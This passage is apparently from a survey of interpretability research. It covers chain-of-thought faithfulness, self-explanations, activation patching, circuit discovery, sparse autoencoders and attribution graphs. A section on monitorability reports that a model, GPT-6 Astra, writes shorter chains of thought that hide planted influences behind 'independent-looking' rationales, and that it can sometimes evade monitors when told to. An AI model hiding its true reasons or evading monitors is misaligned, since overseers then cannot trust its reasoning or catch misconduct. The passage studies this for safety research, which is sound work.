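Another kind of test changes a step in the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, that step probably had little effect on it. Barez and colleagues describe chains in which a model miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without noting the correction. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer than the model did. An analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation found that the model's explanation of how it adds two numbers did not match the method it used.

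*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares editing the text with intervening on activations. The activation test patches in a value that should lead to a particular new answer, then checks whether that answer appears. For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the stated steps passed, against 11.3% for patches at random positions. The usual test, which edits the written step, gave 88.2% on the same items. Text editing probably gives the higher figure because it gives the model a new sentence, which may affect the answer even if the answer did not depend on the original one.

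The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed on only 54.8% of steps, and its pass rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. These models are small, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. Still, the results show that written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer, as most of it does in Qwen3-4B.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

Chain of thought can be useful without being a complete explanation. A safety monitor may only need to know whether a model is cheating on a task, and a partial account can reveal that. Researchers call this property monitorability. The most recent evidence on it is OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which states that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

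OpenAI's system card describes the tests. Astra performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint affected its answer. OpenAI varied what this monitor could see and compared its verdicts with known answers. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains and more of them were empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar, longer length.

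In two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion, the planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 in far less capable models. In the patient-opinion test, however, Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor given only actions and outputs did better with Astra.

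OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models when it was not allowed to reason in writing. This may be the more lasting problem, because a model that can do more of its work within a single forward pass has less need to write that work down, and what it does write explains less. Astra could sometimes evade monitors, but the evidence for this comes largely from tests where it was instructed to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and reported that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol.

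### What self-explanations get right

A model's own explanations can still help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test an explanation much as one would test a LIME surrogate, by checking whether it helps predict the model's answers on similar inputs. They gave 18 models questions based on real data, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in at most two features, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors.

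This design offers some protection against the A and B problem. When A changes and B stays fixed, an explanation that names B should mislead the predictor. Mayne and colleagues found explanations that misled all five predictors in about 6% to 9% of cases for recent large models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the genders were swapped.

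Part of the benefit might come from any sensible explanation, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. It also fell for the other four families, but by less. A model does seem to have some information about itself that an outside model lacks, but explanations from outside models delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The outside models saw only inputs and outputs, so the comparison does not show what an explainer with access to the activations could add.

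All these tests used other models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also involved human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

### Training a model to explain internal data

Researchers can train an explainer on questions whose answers they have obtained by other means. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* for three kinds of question: what kinds of text activate a given feature, how an activation patch would change the output, and how removing a hint from the prompt would change it. For the first kind, they inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a token.

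They compared explainers built from a copy of the target model with explainers built from another model:

| Question | Target model | Source of the correct answer | Copy of the target | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Llama-3.1-8B | Existing automated descriptions | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| What would this patch do? | Qwen3-8B | Running the patch | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
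| What would removing this hint do? | Qwen3-8B | Rerunning without the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

The first row shows a judge's ratings, out of 100, of similarity to the existing description, and the other rows show the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on the patching question and 8.9% on the hint question, so its ability to explain itself came almost entirely from training.

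Li and colleagues call the advantage of the copies "privileged access". For features, the explainer need not be a copy of the target to have this advantage. The older Llama-3-8B and an instruction-trained version of the target did as well as the target's own copy on held-out features, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. Even the copy changes during training while the target stays fixed, so strictly speaking one model is explaining another very similar one.

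The correct answers also vary in quality. Running a patch or removing a hint gives a measured result, but a feature description is itself the noisy output of an automated explanation method. On a separate test of how well a description predicts where the feature is active, the trained explainer scored 45.1, slightly above the 43.3 scored by the descriptions used as ground truth. An explainer can evidently smooth out random errors in its training data, but it has no obvious way to correct systematic ones. Li and colleagues recommend checking these explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

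### Turning activations into text

Some explainers describe activations for which nobody has a correct answer. Activation oracles are models trained to answer free-form questions about activations they receive as input. A natural-language autoencoder describes a given activation without needing a question. Users can read the output of both without knowing about heads or features, but that output is hard to check. An activation contains traces of the preceding text, and a capable explainer can guess what usually goes with such text. A plausible description might therefore reflect the prompt or the explainer's own knowledge as much as anything the model being explained went on to use.

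*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test such descriptions on ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The researchers collected many such edits, some that changed the behaviour and some that did not, and asked another model to predict which ones changed it.

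The predicting model did no better with an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or sparse-autoencoder features than with the transcript alone, although such tools have helped in audits of models with deliberately implanted behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text identified the detail as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to infer the cause from both appearing together, which is the mistake the surrogate makes in the loan example.

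Karvonen and colleagues then used the edits to train models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved on planted hints and new kinds of prompt, neither of which was in the training data. Creating that data required no interpretability tool, because running the edited prompt gave the correct answer. Training models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful because they could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

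## How do researchers find the components that carry out a task?

Researchers can test whether a detail of a prompt affects a model's output by editing that detail and rerunning the model. They can run the same kind of experiment inside the network by keeping the prompt fixed and changing an activation. Most methods for finding circuits either perform this second experiment or estimate its result.

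### Copying one activation

Activation patching on the Mary and John sentence needs two prompts. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end instead, so its correct continuation is "John". The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
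2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head at the last word, with the value from the corrupted run. Later components compute their outputs as usual from the altered value.
4. Record the new logit difference and compare it with the first.

In an invented example, the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run gives −3.5. Patching one head in the clean run lowers the result by 1.5, to 2.0. Patching a head that only signals that some name should come next would probably have no effect, because its output would be nearly the same on both prompts.

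Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe this quantity as an indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis:

effect = m(clean) − m(clean, with z set to z′)

Here m is the metric, z is the component's activation and z′ is its replacement. A 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues is credited with popularising such measurements for neurons and attention heads.

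An analyst can also patch in the other direction, copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer returns. The two directions can give different results. If two heads work like OR, so that either is enough, corrupting one of them changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If they work like AND, so that both are needed, corrupting one is enough to lose the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

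### Isolating one connection

A patched head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do, and activation patching measures the total effect. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one connection, from a sending head to a chosen receiver. The method takes four runs. The first two save the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The third uses the clean prompt but gives the sender its activation from the corrupted prompt and holds every other attention head at its clean value. The change can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers in between, and the analyst saves the receiver's input. The fourth run uses the clean prompt again, replaces only the receiver's input with the saved one, and lets everything after it compute normally.

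If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. The receiver can also be the query, key or value input to another head. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the positions it can read, then uses those weights to mix the value vectors from the same positions. Path patching can therefore distinguish a head that changes where a later head attends from one that changes what the later head copies.

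### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit in GPT-2 small backward from the logits. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference, then for heads that fed those heads, and so on. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

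| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
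| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Induction heads usually help continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "John went … John", they would raise the score of "went". In this circuit, their output instead helps indicate the position of the first "John", which surprised Wang and colleagues.

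The researchers checked the heads' roles with further experiments. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative heads passed the same test with the sign reversed.

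The S-inhibition heads signal both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one or both. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was normally 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the identity reversed, to −0.99 with the position reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed, when the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal has the larger effect, so the model uses the second "John" largely to locate the first.

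### How well did the circuit pass its tests?

To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts with the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from its original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so matching this score is evidently not enough to single out one circuit.

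They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit includes everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. The effects were similar when they removed random sets of heads or entire classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. In a third test, for minimality, they checked whether each head is needed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once certain other heads were gone.

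Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should cause errors. If GPT-2 small relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence for the account, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

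The researchers did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what the MLP layers contribute. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other MLP layer alone had little effect, but ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore need MLP layers that the circuit leaves out to do the task.

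The task has nonetheless become the field's standard test case. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls it one of the most studied tasks, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it with GPT-2 small. The 2026 study reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they only checked whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one. The newer figure may be lower because of stricter scoring or different prompts.

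Later work has revised parts of the account. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident in case it is wrong. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general function, which they called copy suppression: the head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text. Researchers are also more cautious about using the circuit to test new methods, since it probably includes some unnecessary connections and misses some that matter.

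### Pruning edges one by one

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the slowest part of finding a circuit. Its algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the contributions of one component's output to a later component's input. ACDC starts with all the edges and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

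Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's approximately 32,000 edges. All 68 were in a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

ACDC handles redundancy better than testing each edge separately, but not fully. Suppose that either of two edges is enough, as in an OR gate. ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other is still enough. The second edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but misses half of the mechanism, and which half it finds depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected their results.

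### Estimating every patch from a gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges, giving edge attribution patching:

score = (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

Here e is the edge's activation on the clean prompt, e′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The score is a first-order estimate of how much patching the edge would change the metric, and it would be exact if the metric were linear in e. The method then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

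The estimate can be far off when the metric saturates. Suppose the metric depends on one activation a through m(a) = 4a/(1 + a), which rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 4. If the clean value of a is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers the metric from 3 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is only 4/(1 + 3)² = 0.25, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0.25 = −0.75, a quarter of the true effect. If the prompts are swapped, the gradient at a = 0 is 4 and the estimate is (3 − 0) × 4 = +12, four times the true effect of +3.

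Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model completing Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about double the measured values. Even so, the edges ranked highest by the estimates matched the circuits found by humans well, perhaps because finding the important edges does not require measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

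When edges are ranked separately, the top k also may not form a connected path from input to output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from a later variant of the method kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Syed and colleagues, who measured how well circuits agreed with ones found by people, not how well they worked by themselves. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to choose edges jointly instead of scoring each one separately.

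### Better estimates

The variant in that comparison uses integrated gradients. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, Hanna and colleagues added them to edge attribution patching to make the resulting circuits more faithful. The variant averages gradients between the corrupted and clean runs instead of taking the gradient only at the clean value. In the example above, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 1, which gives the correct change of −3. Averaging at only three points, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, gives −2.74. In a real network, the method usually moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other. This changes all the internal activations together, so the estimate for any one edge is no longer exact.

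Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

score = (z′ − z) · ρ

To compute ρ, relevance patching (RelP) holds constant some of the quantities that make a transformer nonlinear, using their values from the clean run. These include the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation and part of the activation function in the MLP layers. For example, the common activation function GELU is x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) depends on x and lies between 0 and 1. RelP fixes Φ(x) and lets only the first x vary.

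The same treatment works for the small function, which is a × [4/(1 + a)]. At a = 3, the bracket equals 1, so ρ = 1. The table compares the estimates for two corrupted values:

| Method | Corrupted value 0 | Corrupted value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patch | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Exact average gradient | −3 | −1 |
| RelP-style coefficient | −3 | −2 |

RelP is exact here only when the corrupted value is zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it in real networks, using 100 pairs of indirect object prompts and eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching was therefore useless there, although it did better elsewhere.

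The gains for attention outputs were smaller, possibly because fixing the attention weights removes any effect that a head has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers in this way, so RelP could underestimate their contribution even when it is accurate for MLP layers. An analyst also has to choose suitable propagation rules for each architecture.

### The same mathematics as input attribution

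Each of these methods has a counterpart among the methods for scoring tokens:

| Calculation | Scores a token | Scores a component or edge |
|---|---|---|
| Change it and rerun | Deletion | Activation patching |
| Multiply by the local gradient | Gradient times input | Attribution patching |
| Average the gradient along a path | Integrated gradients | Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients |
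| Pass relevance backward | Layer-wise relevance propagation | RelP |

Attribution patching and gradient times input have nearly identical formulas. If z is a token's vector and its replacement z′ is zero, the attribution patching score is −z · ∂m/∂z, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed. The sign differs because attribution patching estimates the change caused by removing the vector, while gradient times input estimates what its presence contributes. The methods for components therefore have the same difficulties with saturation and redundancy as the scores for tokens.

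Attribution scores pieces of the text, while circuit analysis scores parts of the network. Scoring components also makes it somewhat easier to choose a baseline, because researchers can use the values the model computes on a second prompt. But a score does not show what a component does, so Wang and colleagues had to examine attention patterns and run separate copying tests to learn that head 9.9 moves names.

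### Choices that the analyst must make

Before searching, the analyst decides how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into individual neurons, and whether to treat each token position separately. Four further choices help define the circuit, and two analysts who choose differently may find different circuits for the same behaviour.

The first is the type of ablation. Replacing an activation with zero is simple, but later components may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages instead. Other researchers prefer a value from a specific corrupted prompt, because both zero and an average can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, however, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with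 zeros.

The corrupted prompt determines which part of the behaviour the circuit has to explain. Swapping the roles of Mary and John still repeats a name, so researchers may miss heads that only detect that *some* name is repeated. Using three unrelated names removes the repetition and can reveal those heads.

The choice of metric affects which components a search finds, because components can work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the logit difference, it missed the negative name mover heads, since removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. KL divergence cannot be used for basic attribution patching, because it is at its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so every gradient is zero at that point and every edge gets a score of zero. The choice of metric also depends on whether researchers want only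 the components that help with a task or all components that affect it, including harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark treats these as separate searches.

Finally, the analyst chooses the circuit's size, either directly through k or indirectly through τ. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that may match the model less well, and there is no natural cutoff for which components belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they chose their eight backup heads somewhat arbitrarily, by taking those with an effect above 2%. The benchmark tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, to avoid relying on a single cutoff.

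## How are computations traced through learned features?

Heads and MLP layers are convenient units for a circuit because the architecture already separates them, but a single head or layer can do many unrelated jobs on different texts. Dividing the model further into individual neurons (the numbers inside an MLP layer after the nonlinear function) doesn't solve this problem, because many neurons also respond to unrelated concepts.

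### Superposition

The usual explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition. A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. As a small invented example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

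A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean either B or C, so that neuron has no single meaning. The direction of A is more informative, because its dot product with the activations is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is. Replacing negative values with zero then gives the right answer in all three cases. If A and B are both present, however, the result falls to 0.5, so superposition works well only when few concepts are present at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many more directions can be nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less.

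### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which directions a model uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns candidates by rewriting each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

encoder: f = ReLU(W x + c)

decoder: x̂ = f₁v₁ + … + fₘvₘ + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

The encoder computes how active each of the m features is, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction vᵢ by its activity fᵢ. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second part pushes most of the activities to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

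This penalty also lowers the activities of features that remain active. Suppose a single feature of unit length has a true strength of 3 and the SAE assigns it activity f. The loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the activity is 2.5. Newer designs are meant to avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU sets an activity to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, while TopK keeps only the k largest activities.

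Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which output tokens it promotes. The labels are approximate. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) grouped one feature under "Michael Jordan" even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

### Removing what a classifier should not use

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined SAEs with the gradient-based patching methods used for heads and edges. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. Each activation x is then the sum of a reconstruction from features, x̂, and an error, ε, which accounts for 1–15% of the variance. They treated every feature and error as a node, used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one, and kept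 the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold.

On sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the features, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed. Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, and the resulting 86-node circuit recovered only 21% of the performance.

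Their most striking result came from a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They then found a circuit of 67 features behind its outputs, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession after looking at the kinds of text that activated them. Many, for example, promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

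| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the original biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time, so the edit removed nearly all the dependence on it. The researchers chose the features without needing biographies of male nurses or female professors. The same approach failed with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons to remove, the classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

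Removing the features changed what the classifier relied on, which is good evidence that they mattered to it. It is weaker evidence that the method would expose an unknown bias, because the researchers chose gender as the unwanted signal themselves and features for gendered words are easy to recognise.

### Transcoders

SAE features describe the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. Because the layer is nonlinear, the effect of any feature that enters it depends on what else is active. A transcoder deals with this by imitating the layer. It takes the layer's input x and predicts its output y through sparse features:

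a = σ(W_enc x), ŷ = W_dec a

Here σ is a function such as JumpReLU, and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Once transcoders replace the MLP layers, a feature in one layer has a fixed connection through the residual stream to a feature in a later layer. The strength of this connection is the dot product of the vector the earlier feature adds to the stream and the vector the later feature's encoder uses to read from it.

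A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′)

and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers. The advantage is shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders for each layer gave a path made up of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The CLT represented them all with features in layer 1. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the CLT version hid. If the original model does the same, the shorter path misrepresents it.

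Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. Replacing all of the research model's MLP layers with its largest CLT left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with high confidence. This agreement is too low for the replacement to explain individual outputs without further correction.

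### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues make that correction separately for each prompt. One of their examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". To build an attribution graph for it, they take seven steps:

1. Run the original model, save its activations, and replace each MLP layer's output with the CLT's reconstruction.
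2. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from that run.
3. Add an error node at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. The result, the local replacement model, now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every input token, active feature and error node on later features and on the output logits.
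5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role into "supernodes".
7. Change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether the later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The direct effect of a source s on a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activity and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In an invented example, a "say DAG" feature might receive 2.0 from "Digital" features, 1.5 from "Analytics", 1.0 from "Group" and −0.5 from an error node. Its total input is then exactly 4.0, and it is active if 4.0 exceeds its threshold. The formula is gradient times input again, applied to a model in which most of the nonlinearity has been frozen or replaced.

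Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Grouping features takes more judgement. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat them as one. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

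To intervene, the researchers usually reversed the sign of a group's activity. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph. Such tests were easier to pass because the researchers froze attention patterns during the intervention and reported the range of layers where it had the largest effect on the output.

The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. Making the same change in the local replacement model and the original model produced effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew substantially over later layers. Each edge therefore describes the replacement model exactly but is only a hypothesis about the original, and a long chain of edges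 is less reliable than a short one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test because the researchers could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found three parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One computes the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other two estimate the size of the answer, one roughly and one more precisely, and lead to features for a sum near 92. The last digit and the estimated size together determine the answer. For example, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

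The "_6 + _9" feature is an entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like it. A feature adds up contributions from the two numbers, say g(a) + h(b), and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose one feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

if both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step that recognises particular combinations avoids the problem.

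Interventions provided evidence that the pathways are separate. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disabled the last-digit pathway but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes disrupted the estimate of the sum but not its last digit.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that when asked how it got its answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The circuit also gets a last digit of 5 from 6 and 9, but the rest of its method is different. In the school method the tens digit depends on the carry, while the circuit estimates the size of the sum separately.

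The estimate near 92 remained when the last-digit pathway failed. This is better evidence that the model does not use the school method than the answer of 98, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. This example is the clearest case of a model's own explanation not matching its circuit. The model probably learned the explanation from text in which people describe carrying, which would not teach it to report its own features.

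The circuit account also depends on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, because they had looked only at text that activated it. They found the mistake by recording the feature's activity on every possible sum. No such complete set of inputs exists for other features, such as those related to refusing a harmful request.

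### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they don't explain how the model computed them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows information flowing from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that heads attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". For the same reason, an attribution graph of the Mary and John sentence would miss how the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John".

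In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945, option B, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues eventually found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, but only by investigating outside the graph.

In principle, the same features can explain attention. Writing the activations at each position as sums of features turns a head's comparison of the query at position i with the key at position j into

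score(i, j) = Σ over pairs (p, q) of fₚ(i) × f_q(j) × (W_Q vₚ) · (W_K v_q)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" at the current position with "the previous word was Aunt" at the earlier one. But 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs for every head, and several heads may share the work. Anthropic researchers added pairwise scores of this kind to attribution graphs later in 2025.

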